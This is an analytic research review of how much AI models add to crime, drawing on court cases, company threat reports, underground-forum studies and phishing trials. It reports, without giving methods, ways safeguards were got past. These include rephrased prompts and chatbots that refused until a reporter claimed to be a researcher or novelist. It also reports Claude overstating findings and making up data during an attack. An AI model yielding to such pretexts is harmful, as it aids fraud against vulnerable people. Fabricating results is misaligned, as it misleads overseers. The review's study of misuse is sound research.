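| Streamer impersonation, US (sentenced November 2026) | AI cloning software | Imitated a popular streamer | A fake endorsement deal |

The Japanese malware case comes closest to direct evidence of uplift. In March 2023 Ryuki Hayashi, then unemployed, used chatbots to write a program that would encrypt a victim's files and demand cryptocurrency. He had no background in IT, according to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024). Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he finished the code in under six hours, rephrasing his prompts until they got past the chatbots' safeguards. Pan's *日本首例!日媒:25岁男子利用AI制造计算机病毒,被判刑* (2024), citing the newspaper Yomiuri, reports that Hayashi admitted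 he could not have made the virus without generative AI.

Hayashi's lack of training makes his admission believable, although a defendant may blame the chatbot to seem less culpable. Even so, he might have been able to commit a ransomware attack without AI. Japan's National Police Agency describes groups that supply ransomware to people with little technical knowledge in return for a share of the ransom. Hayashi could have tried to join one, though it might have turned him away as a beginner.

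Police found the man's program on devices they had seized after arresting him over SIM-card fraud, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). Making such a program is itself a crime in Japan, so AI may well have added one crime, but it added no ransomware losses. Pan reports that the man would probably have used the program if police had not arrested him first.

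It is also unclear which release should count as the cause. Prosecutors said Hayashi used an "unofficial version of ChatGPT", which could mean another company's website connected to OpenAI's model or a different model offered under the ChatGPT name. Trend Micro concludes that he used several AI services. If so, removing any one of them might not have stopped him.

The court sentenced Hayashi to three years in prison, suspended for four years. According to Pan, the court called making a virus for money a serious crime but took into account that he had admitted the facts and shown remorse. It did not need to decide whether he could have made the virus without AI, because the offence was complete once he had made it.

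In the phone-contract case, AI was one of several things the offenders needed. The Japan Times (2025) reports that three boys aged 14 to 16 obtained at least 2,500 mobile phone subscriptions in about six months and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency. The oldest led development of a program, made with ChatGPT, that logged in to customers' Rakuten Mobile accounts and ordered new lines. The boys had bought the logins from a contact on Telegram, and police found 3.3 billion sets of IDs and passwords on their computers.

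Orders averaged about 14 a day, which three teenagers could have placed by hand. They needed software mainly to find out which of the stolen logins worked, and criminals had automated that step long before ChatGPT. The company made the fraud easier by asking existing customers for only an ID and password when they added a line. The National Police Agency reports that two other boys later copied the method and were also caught, but it mentions AI only for the original group. If the imitators did not use AI, the weak identity check mattered more than the chatbot.

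The boy who attacked the streaming service Bandai Channel probably needed AI even less. He had been programming since about the fourth grade and found the flaw himself by analysing the company's data traffic, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*. ChatGPT then helped him write the program that cancelled 46,812 accounts. When the company blocked him, he changed his internet address about 30 times and carried on. He could probably have written the program unaided, so ChatGPT may only have saved him time.

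The internet café case is less clear. A 17-year-old allegedly took about 7.25 million member records from the Kaikatsu Club chain with a program he had made using ChatGPT. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he told investigators it was fun to find vulnerabilities. This suggests some skill, but it doesn't prove that he could have written the program on his own. Police could test this by asking him to write a similar one without a chatbot.

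In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene images. The U.S. Department of Justice says that data from the images showed he was using an AI image website, but he had also made illegal images with photo-editing software, an older substitute for AI. Without the website, he would probably still have made some images, though perhaps fewer or less realistic ones.

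The judges in Anderegg's case came closer than the other courts to asking what effect AI-made images have on crime. They had to decide whether the government could prosecute Anderegg for possessing, in his own home, obscene images of children who don't exist. The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might normalise abuse, and that banning them would shrink the market for real material. The judges held that a 2002 Supreme Court decision had already rejected these arguments. They also found the research on whether such material leads to abuse inconclusive. The opinion therefore doesn't settle whether AI-made images increase or reduce other abuse, and the judges did not consider what Anderegg would have done without Stable Diffusion.

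The ruling also affects what a researcher can count. The judges upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remain. In the states this court covers, someone who keeps similar images at home may therefore have a constitutional defence against a possession charge. Comparing prosecutions between countries would partly measure such differences in law.

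In fraud cases, the sum stolen can make AI look more important than it was. *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer* (Phillips, 2026) reports the sentencing of a man who used AI cloning software to pose as the streamer. He tricked the creators of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, into paying about $260,000 for a fake endorsement. AI could account for the whole loss if they paid only because of the imitation, or for none of it if an exchange of emails would have persuaded them.

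A larger case shows how hard it can be to separate AI's contribution from that of other tools. *AI Music Fraudster Forced To Face The Music With 18-Month Sentence* (Leong, 2026) describes a North Carolina musician who used AI and bot farms, which are networks of automated accounts, to collect over $10 million in streaming royalties. The AI-made music would have earned him little without bots to play it. The bots could have played other music, but millions of plays on a small catalogue might have attracted attention sooner. To estimate how much of the $10 million was due to AI, an analyst would need to know how much he could have made without AI before the streaming services noticed.

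### What AI companies report

AI companies see crimes that never reach a court, including some by people whom local police cannot reach. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes banning networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Some of the company's leads came from outside its chat logs. One network sent a scam text message to an OpenAI investigator, who received its WhatsApp messages and could compare them with what the network had asked ChatGPT to write. OpenAI and Meta also exchanged information about offenders.

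The scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce material for websites and social media. One group created fake investment experts, pasted in what appeared to be victims' messages and had the model reply as the experts. Another staged WhatsApp conversations between an "expert" and several supposed investors, and had ChatGPT translate them all from Chinese in a single block. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work, such as assigning desks and dormitory places.

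OpenAI concludes that most of these groups were "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks" and used it mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. This is evidence against new kinds of scam, but it doesn't establish how many more scams there were. A group that works faster can try the same scam on more people, so findings like this don't show that the model adds little crime, though people sometimes take them as evidence for that.

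Translation may be especially important because it lets offenders reach victims in other countries. In an investigation with Japanese police, Indian authorities arrested six people in May 2025 over fake virus warnings aimed at Japanese computer users. According to Japan's National Police Agency, the group used generative AI to choose targets, create the warnings and translate them into Japanese. Ordinary translation software could have translated the warnings. A chatbot adds more if the offender also has to answer a victim's questions in natural Japanese.

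OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, and says people ask for this help millions of times a month. If there were three million such requests in a month and the ratio were three to one, there would also be a million uses for scams that month. The ratio is a poor guide to the balance of harm, because a person who checks a suspicious message protects one potential victim, while a scammer can send a single generated message to thousands. But many scam uses may produce nothing that fools anyone. To measure the protection, an analyst has to count the losses it prevented rather than conversations.

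Anthropic has made stronger claims about what its model Claude added. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a ransomware seller, apparently based in Britain, who charged $400 to $1,200 for a package. The company concluded that he could not have built essential parts of it without Claude. This is better evidence than a defendant's own statement, because a long series of requests can reveal what the user doesn't understand. But it doesn't show what the seller might have done without Claude, such as paying a programmer, or whether his customers would have bought from somebody else.

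Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. That estimate doesn't show how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI. A state with plenty of trained hackers could have assigned people to the same targets, though perhaps only by leaving other targets alone.

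Outside researchers doubted how much of the attack was new. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025) reports objections including that the attackers had relied on widely available hacking tools and succeeded against few targets. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that would let defenders look for the same attack. Anthropic had already acknowledged that the attackers relied mainly on existing open-source tools, and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. The objections weaken the claim of a new capability, but they don't rule out that Claude saved the attackers a lot of labour.

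Such findings can also become exaggerated as others repeat them. A review by Japan's National Police Agency cites a private company's report that a state-backed group used AI to carry out a cyberattack "without human intervention" (人間の介入なしに). The review doesn't name the company, but the description fits Anthropic's report, in which people did intervene. Someone who read about the case only in the review would think the attack needed less human skill than Anthropic had found.

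These reports mainly describe selected cases, which cannot be used to calculate a rate. OpenAI's report on the scam networks does not say how many accounts it closed, how many victims there were or how much money they lost. It also leaves out users who gave up after a refusal or got useless answers. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with fraud, 30 get something useful and the company publishes the three most striking cases. Readers would learn that the model can help a fraudster, but not that 970 of the people who asked got nothing useful.

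The companies also don't know what happens after a ban. OpenAI says that scammers, especially large scam centres, very often try to start again with some changes. If they open a new account or switch to a model they can download, the ban may have moved the crime without reducing it. The companies can't see how people use downloaded models, so the lack of open-weight cases in their abuse reports isn't evidence that offenders rarely use such models.

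### When the AI belongs to the victim

An investigator can correctly report that a crime involved AI and still mislead others about the AI's role. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, Futurism reported in November 2026.

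The tool was one of Binance's own. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the use of Binance's own tool was the only new part of the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. A database that recorded only whether a crime involved AI would still count the full $6.3 billion as AI losses, about seven times the losses in all the complaints that the FBI labelled "AI related" in 2025.

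The theft may still have depended on AI. If the hackers could not have reached the money without the tool, they succeeded because Binance had installed it, and the release of the underlying model may also have been a cause. The tool added little if, after months of preparation, they could have found another way in. A developer could not have removed this weakness by refusing to help criminals or closing their accounts, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer. An analyst should therefore record separately who used the AI, who owned it and what it did.

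A record can also name a model whose brand the criminals imitated. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 948* covers a phishing campaign in which fraudsters posed as OpenAI and asked people to renew a $24 monthly ChatGPT subscription. The entry lists both FraudGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, and ChatGPT as implicated AI systems. The summary doesn't say that the fraudsters used ChatGPT to write the emails, but a researcher who searched the database for crimes involving ChatGPT would still find this one.

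### Estimating the cases missing from two lists

Court records, company reports and incident databases are all incomplete, but the overlap between any two of them can give an idea of how many cases both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks.

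Suppose prosecutors' announcements contain 60 cases in which offenders used AI, and an incident database contains 40. Twelve cases are on both lists. The prosecutors' list therefore includes 12 of the database's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all cases, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. As a formula:

estimated total = (cases on first list × cases on second list) / cases on both = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

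The two lists contain 88 different cases (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. The estimate is imprecise because only 12 cases appear on both lists. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 191, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 265.

The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is rarely true of AI crimes, because the lists' compilers use the same sources. The AI Incident Database's reports on the Anderegg case include the Justice Department's press release and The Washington Post's *In novel case, U.S. charges man with making child sex abuse images* (2024), which cites a statement from the same department. The case didn't reach the database independently, so its presence on both lists is weak evidence of how many other cases are missing.

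Shared sources increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 200 cases and the prosecutors' list again has 60. The database's editors copy 20 of those and find another 20 through their own research, four of which are also on the prosecutors' list. The overlap is now 24, and the estimate falls to (60 × 40) / 24 = 100, half the true total. Publicity can have a similar effect without any copying, because a shocking case is more likely than a routine one to appear on both lists.

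Other errors make the estimate too high. If a researcher overlooks four of the 12 matches, perhaps because one list gives the defendant's name and the other only "a Wisconsin man", the estimate rises to (60 × 40) / 8 = 300. The same case can also appear more than once on a single list. An OECD incident monitor logged the appeal court's decision on Anderegg in *US Court Rules Private Possession of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Protected* (2026), almost three years after Meta reported the images. Anyone who counts such entries by month would record an incident in August 2026, although the alleged crime took place in 2023.

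The estimate is also too high when the lists cover different kinds of offender. If one list came from OpenAI's bans and the other from searches of home computers with downloaded models, few cases could be on both, and the formula would give a large hidden total. A third list can help by letting researchers check whether some pairs of lists overlap more or less than they would by chance.

Adding more lists doesn't help count cases that had no chance of appearing on any of them. If someone runs a downloaded model at home, commits a fraud that nobody connects with AI and never comes to the attention of the police, then prosecutors, AI companies and journalists won't know about the case. The formula would still give 200 even if there were 300 such cases in addition to the 200 in the example. Some of these offenders do discuss their tools on underground forums, which researchers can read.

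## Studies of underground forums and markets

People trade criminal tools, services and advice on underground forums. Beginners ask for help, buyers review what they bought and sellers post prices. Researchers can read these posts to learn about crimes that never reached the police. They can also learn about failed attempts, which court records and company reports mostly leave out, and about the tools offenders relied on before AI.

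The largest study of this kind is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, in which Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas found that beginners had gained little from AI coding tools.

### How Hughes, Collier and Thomas chose what to read

The data come from CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues narrowed it down in four steps:

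1. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain-language requests). If one post matched, they kept the whole thread. This gave 808,526 threads.
2. They dropped threads that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. That left 97,895 threads, the latest from December 2025.
3. They ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics, of which they judged 11 to be about AI, and they counted the threads on each topic every month.
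4. Two researchers read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to coding with AI. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About four-fifths of the threads the language model picked were relevant, but most were long discussions about coding, which were rare on the forums. The random threads showed other uses of AI that were far more common. Someone who read only the model's picks would have wrongly concluded that criminals use AI mainly to write software.

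*AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's press release about the study, says the researchers analysed a dataset of 100 million posts. They searched a collection of that size, but based their conclusions about how offenders use AI mainly on the threads they read.

### What forum users reported

None of the AI topics exceeded 100 threads in any month. In the threads they read, Hughes and colleagues found many people who said chatbots saved them time on ordinary programming, often for a day job or a hobby. Those who benefited could usually program already, because they had to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a model built in. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with a chatbot's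 help, another mocked the method as easy for a security analyst to counter.

AI was more useful in schemes that offenders had already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. One seller of fake romantic content described answering messages in a cloned voice and, if a customer wanted proof, appearing on a live video call with a deepfaked face. Other people filled websites with machine-written articles to earn money from advertising. Much of this activity is a nuisance rather than a crime, so an estimate of uplift shouldn't count all of it.

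The same technology also reduced some of these people's income. Owners of spam websites complained of losing visitors to chatbots and Google's AI summaries. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them, and that the remaining targets had become more suspicious. These losses offset some of the uplift, but counting only the scammers who use AI would miss them.

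Safeguards on mainstream chatbots seem to have had some effect. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale misuse more expensive, even though determined offenders get past them. If so, releasing a model's weights adds some crime compared with offering the model only through the developer's servers. But the complaints about the quality of open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025. These models have improved since, and many attackers in autumn 2026 found them good enough.

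### Why coding skill was rarely the obstacle

Hughes and colleagues argue that better coding tools changed little because a shortage of coding skill rarely held cybercrime back. A beginner can already download a script, buy a kit or rent an attack service. The harder tasks are running the business, dealing with customers, avoiding detection and laundering the proceeds.

A gang might be able to write software for ten frauds a month but launder the proceeds of only four. If a model doubles the gang's programming output, the gang still commits four frauds a month. If the model instead doubles how much the gang can launder, the gang commits eight. The uplift depends on whether the model helps with the task that limits the gang, so a high score on a programming benchmark is weak evidence of added crime.

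This argument applies best to high-volume crime that relies on ready-made tools. Breaking into a well-defended company takes hours of skilled work, and an AI agent that does this work could remove that limit on such crime. Hughes and colleagues looked for discussion of agents that run the business side of cybercrime, such as managing servers or moving money, and found almost none. Either offenders had not yet automated the tasks that limit them, or they were not talking about it.

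### Evidence from more exclusive forums

Hughes and colleagues describe the forums they studied as low-level, so skilled professionals may be talking elsewhere. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) includes several forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers used a security company's search tools to find 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 and kept 163 conversations, with messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. Participants showed high technical expertise in about a third of these conversations.

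These more expert users had similar doubts. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still experimental in the first half of 2025 and looked more promising for scams than for malware. Some people proposed automated callers that could talk to victims in a local accent, or chatbots for rehearsing a deception. Others complained that AI-written code was full of errors.

Many users also feared leaving evidence. Experienced users warned that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and one advised members to imagine themselves in an investigator's office whenever they opened a chat. Some users preferred open-weight models because they offer more privacy and refuse fewer requests, while others called them far too weak for serious work. Of 61 conversations about legal AI tools, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude.

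Dupont and colleagues excluded discussions of sexual imagery because most came from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question. Their cautious conclusion therefore doesn't apply to crimes involving such imagery, where the case for uplift from open-weight models is strongest.

### Products sold as criminal AI

Press coverage has often focused on "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards or as specially trained for crime. WormGPT and FraudGPT are the best known. Lin and colleagues studied 212 such products in 2023 and reported in *Malla* that they ran on eight underlying models, so a count of products would greatly overstate how many models contribute to crime. Fourteen of the products were commercial services, and the other 198 were projects their makers had put online for anyone to use. One service, FreedomGPT, used an "uncensored" version of Llama 2,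 an open-weight model from Meta.

By 2025, few of the many criminal AI products named on forums were still established. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 products in 50 conversations, but only six came up more than twice. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, many resold access to a mainstream model, and forum users described short-lived services and disputes over quality.

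Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to dark AI and much speculation about its future, but no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded with it. People claiming to be the developers of one withdrawn product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get the same results without it. If they were right, the product added almost nothing beyond the underlying model, though it could still have helped customers who didn't know how to get around the model's safeguards themselves. Interest in these products declined from early 2024 as users turned to the mainstream models.

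Open-weight models with their safeguards removed seem even rarer in the adverts. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three forums and, after filtering and checking, found only 32 that referred to such models. Twenty promoted applications built on the models, and in the other 12, skilled users explained how to run a model privately. But people who can download a model for free have little reason to buy or sell it, so a shortage of adverts is weak evidence that few people use one.

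### Comparing the three main studies

| | Lin and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 | January–July 2025 | November 2022–December 2025, later extended to July 2026 |
| Material | 212 criminal AI products | 163 conversations on 21 forums | 97,895 threads, of which they read 3,203 |
| Main result | Products could write malicious code and phishing messages | Offenders were experimenting, with more promise in scams than in malware | Gains went mostly to skilled users and schemes that were already automated |
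| Main gap | How much crime customers committed | Sexual imagery | Organised groups and states |

Lin and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the other two, although it looks more alarming. Their study tested what the products could produce when researchers used them, while the forum studies looked at what offenders said they had done with AI. A chatbot can write a working program that its customer cannot adapt, or that is no better than a free script.

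The agreement between Dupont and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues is more useful, because the two teams used different collections and chose threads differently. Both found that offenders preferred mainstream models to dark AI and doubted its value for malware. The studies aren't fully independent, though, because their collections may include some of the same forums and both depend on what offenders choose to write.

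### Forum data from 2026

Opinion of AI on criminal forums had been shifting slowly. In November 2023, the security company Sophos found a lot of scepticism about AI there. A year later, its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* reported that a handful of users had begun to use AI, mostly for spam and for collecting public information about targets. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes AI as a prominent topic but adds that many of the claims about it had not been validated. Sophos sells security products and has little to gain from playing down a threat, which makes its caution more believable.

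Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026 and found that vibe coding had become widespread on the forums since January, so the earlier description of adoption as patchy no longer applied. The original finding about beginners still held, because only people who were already skilled used vibe coding effectively.

The new evidence on how widespread vibe coding has become is weaker than the evidence in the original study. Hughes and colleagues read 575 threads for the update, 548 of them picked by a language model. In the original study, picking threads this way made coding with AI look much more common than it was. The finding that skilled users benefit most is less vulnerable to this problem, because it comes from comparing people who were all discussing AI coding.

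The total number of threads also rose, from 97,895 to 175,290. If all the extra threads date from the seven months after the original sample, the number of threads per month roughly quadrupled. Some of the increase could instead come from forums that the Cambridge centre had added to its collection.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched one forum, Dread, for 32 AI-related expressions. Their data covered 373,024 posts and comments from nine boards about fraud and hacking, up to January 2026. Only 1,102 (0.3%) contained a match, and 62% of the matches were on the hacking board. The bank fraud board had three matches and the money laundering board had five. At the overall rate, those two boards would have had about 19 and 33, so their small size doesn't explain the low counts.

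This pattern fits the argument that AI has done little for the tasks that are bottlenecks in cybercrime. But Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI is of little use for those tasks, offenders will adopt it later, or they already use it without saying so. Their summary describes AI as saturating the boards where people share technical knowledge. That seems too strong, because only about 1% of posts and comments on the hacking board mention it.

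They also report that AI mentions became 20 times as frequent after ChatGPT's release. Part of that increase was inevitable because they searched for product names such as "ChatGPT", which nobody could have mentioned before the products existed. A fairer comparison would track what people asked for, such as help writing a phishing message, regardless of the tool they used.

These data all end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, so the studies provide no evidence for or against that rise. Their findings about beginners also may not apply to the agents that attackers used then.

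### What silence on a forum can show

Much of the case for a small uplift rests on researchers not having found beginners who describe committing serious crimes with AI. This absence is informative only if such beginners would probably have written about their success.

Suppose a model has enabled 200 beginners to commit crimes, and each has a 1% chance of posting a convincing account that the researchers find. The chance that the researchers find none is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the model has enabled only 20 beginners, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Finding none is therefore about six times as likely with 20 beginners as with 200, which makes it fairly good evidence for the smaller number. But if successful offenders are more secretive and each has only a 0.1% chance of posting such an account, the probability of finding none is about 82% with 200 beginners and 98% with 20, so finding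 none provides almost no evidence about which number is right.

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect forum users to post about AI if it helped them commit crime. Sellers of criminal tools would gain customers and status by demonstrating that AI works. Users also discussed AI at length in the areas where it did help, such as spam websites and romance scams. The second reason is persuasive because it shows that these communities share their successes.

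The incentive to share methods differs between crimes. Someone who makes a little money from spam can earn more by selling a guide to it, but someone with a new way into company networks would lose it by posting it, since security companies also read the forums. Dupont and colleagues warn that users may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some posters are undercover analysts. They also cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that AI makes online scams larger and more profitable. AI may be producing real gains that forum users rarely discuss, or the most successful scammers may be the ones who can afford AI tools.

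Organised groups have even less reason to post on these forums. The scam centres that OpenAI found using ChatGPT for daily work have their own staff to ask, and state hackers don't seek advice from strangers. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left states and serious organised crime out of their study, so their finding applies to forum users, who may account for a small share of total losses.

The monthly counts probably miss relevant threads. Hughes and colleagues checked six boards devoted to AI and found that the topic model had not assigned 43.7% of the threads there to any topic. If it missed the same share of every topic, a topic with 100 counted threads would really have about 178. That is still a small number, but the model probably missed a larger share of threads about new techniques. It needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it could not pick out a technique that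 appeared in only a few.

A falling count is also hard to interpret. Threads about automating articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think people stopped asking once the methods worked. Threads about dark AI also declined, but in that case the researchers found that people were disappointed or had moved to other models. They could distinguish the two kinds of decline only by reading the threads, so the number of threads is a poor measure of how much offenders use AI.

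### Prices and job advertisements

Prices are useful evidence because they can change even when successful offenders say nothing. If a model can replace a service that criminals pay for, such as translating scam messages, the price of that service should fall after the model's release. Researchers could compare that price with the price of a service a language model can't provide, such as collecting cash by courier. If both prices fall, the cause is probably something other than AI.

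A lower price does not by itself mean more crime. For example, a new model might cut the price of a set of phishing messages from $50 to $10, raising the number of fraudsters who buy it from 300 to 500. The original 300 would save $40 each but might commit the same frauds as before, while the other 200 would be new buyers. To estimate the uplift, researchers need to know how many people enter the market, not just how far the price falls. Sales alone could mislead them, because fraudsters who write their own messages with a free model stop buying any, and sales could fall while phishing grows.

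One advert that Dupont and colleagues collected, posted on Exploit.in in June 2025, offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. If criminals pay $80 for a hosted model when they could download another for free, the free one is not a perfect substitute for them. But $80 is the asking price, and some buyers may want the account for ordinary purposes.

Researchers could also track prices to measure how well safeguards hold, as Hughes and colleagues suggest. In 2023, someone on a forum they studied was selling fake nude images of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Customers pay for such images only if they can't easily make them themselves, so the price should drop towards zero if an unrestricted image model becomes easy to use. A drop after a particular release, with no similar drop before it, would be some of the most direct market evidence that the release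 had made the crime easier.

In 2026 forum users reported falling prices for software work. Prices could have fallen because AI was replacing programmers, or because programmers who had lost legitimate jobs were competing for criminal ones. Completed sales are better evidence than adverts, because sellers also advertise things they don't have, including access to AI models.

Benoît Dupont told Help Net Security that defenders could track the share of malicious products whose sellers claim to use AI. This share would be an easy early warning, but it measures marketing as well as use. One seller in his study boasted that a product was not "AI generated". If buyers came to distrust AI, sellers could stop claiming to use it even while using it more.

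Job advertisements may be harder to distort, because an employer has little reason to advertise for help that a chatbot provides for free. If adverts for writers of scam messages disappeared after a release while adverts for cash couriers continued, the model would probably have replaced the writers. Dread's Jobs4Crypto board would suit this comparison, but Sundriyal and colleagues left it out because it serves the whole forum.

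Adverts can also show what AI has not replaced. In May 2025 a Dread user offered $120 an hour to anyone who could recommend AI models for illegal hacking questions and help set them up. At least for this user, a free model was not enough without expert help. Researchers can test how common that problem is by giving a model to some beginners, withholding it from others and comparing what the two groups achieve.

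## Controlled experiments on what a model adds

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model. Both groups then attempt a harmless stand-in for a crime, such as persuading volunteers to click a link or breaking into a practice computer. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their success is probably due to the model. Researchers can therefore observe what happens both with and without the model, but only for the stand-in, which leaves out much of what a real crime involves.

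### What the control group can use

The tools that researchers allow the control group set the baseline for measuring what a model adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of laboratory work rather than crime, controlled those tools unusually tightly. Novices attended four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks, using laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. One group could use the internet and language models, while the other had the internet with firewalls that blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of the group without them, so the models gave no measurable help with finishing it.

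The control group could read online forums but could not post on them or message anyone for advice. This rule kept participants from getting AI help indirectly, but it also stopped them from asking other people for help, which real offenders can do. A hacking trial with the same rule would exclude the advice that beginners get on underground forums, so it might overstate what a model adds.

The measured effect also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved coding problems on a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies differ in several ways, but one plausible reason for their different results is that a model can help someone answer questions about a procedure without enabling them to carry it out.

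Both studies compared AI with no AI, but a release decision depends on what a new model adds to those already available. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a task with ordinary tools, 40% with the best model they can already download, and 45% with a new one. A trial whose control group has no AI would measure a gain of 35 percentage points, even though releasing the new model would add only five. Researchers could measure the smaller gain by including a third group that uses the older model, but the main trials of phishing, scams and hacking have no such group.

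### Phishing trials

In one of the earliest phishing trials, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested four kinds of email on 112 people from around university campuses. Participants had listed some of their hobbies, favourite brands and newsletters, but did not know they would receive phishing emails. Generic phishing emails from online databases had a click rate of 19–28%, and emails written by GPT-4 had a rate of 30–44%. Emails the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, an expert method for making a message credible and relevant to its recipient, had a rate of 69–79%. When GPT-4 followed the same method, the rate was 43–81%.

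Whether GPT-4 helped depends on what the fraudster would have done without it. Having GPT-4 write the whole email gained clicks for someone who would otherwise have copied a generic one, but someone who already knew the expert method would have lost clicks that way, though they would have saved time.

In their next trial, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues used newer models and randomly divided 101 people into four groups. One group received generic emails and another received emails written by human experts. For the other two, an automated tool searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a tailored message. In one of these AI groups, the researchers could correct the emails before the tool sent them.

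In 2025, Fred Heiding also worked with journalists on Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, which tested nine emails from five chatbots on 108 older volunteers. Two larger trials took place at universities. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI emails against those of communications professionals on about 9,000 employees, and *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* was part of a university's security training. According to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), cybersecurity students at Brigham Young University wrote scam messages by hand and with GPT-4, using personal details that participants had supplied.

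| Trial | Success of human-written messages | Success of AI-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | Similar to AI | Similar to human professionals, sometimes better |
| Reuters | No comparison | About 11% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2026) | 12% generic, 54% expert | 54% automated, 56% with human corrections |
| *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* | 3.9% generic, 24.2% tailored | 10.0% tailored |
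| Brigham Young University | 21% | 28% |

The Reuters test had no human-written emails for comparison, so the 11% doesn't measure what the chatbots added. The article mentions that 5.8% of test emails sent by clients of the security company Proofpoint fooled employees, but those were different emails sent to different people. The reporters also picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, as a criminal might. Their test is better evidence about safeguards. Most of the chatbots at first refused to help defraud older people, then agreed when a reporter claimed to be a researcher or a novelist.

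AI and human experts tied at 54%, but the comparison is rough. A formatting error changed how the links appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The experts also wrote one broad invitation to join a research project, while the AI tailored each message. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates of AI and expert emails could differ by as much as 28 percentage points in either direction.

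*A Large-Scale Study* is a better guide to how AI compares with a person who also tailors each email. Its human-tailored emails had more than twice the click rate of its AI-tailored ones. None of the nine earlier studies it lists compared AI emails with personalised emails written by people, so some claims that AI is as good at phishing as humans are based on comparisons with generic human emails.

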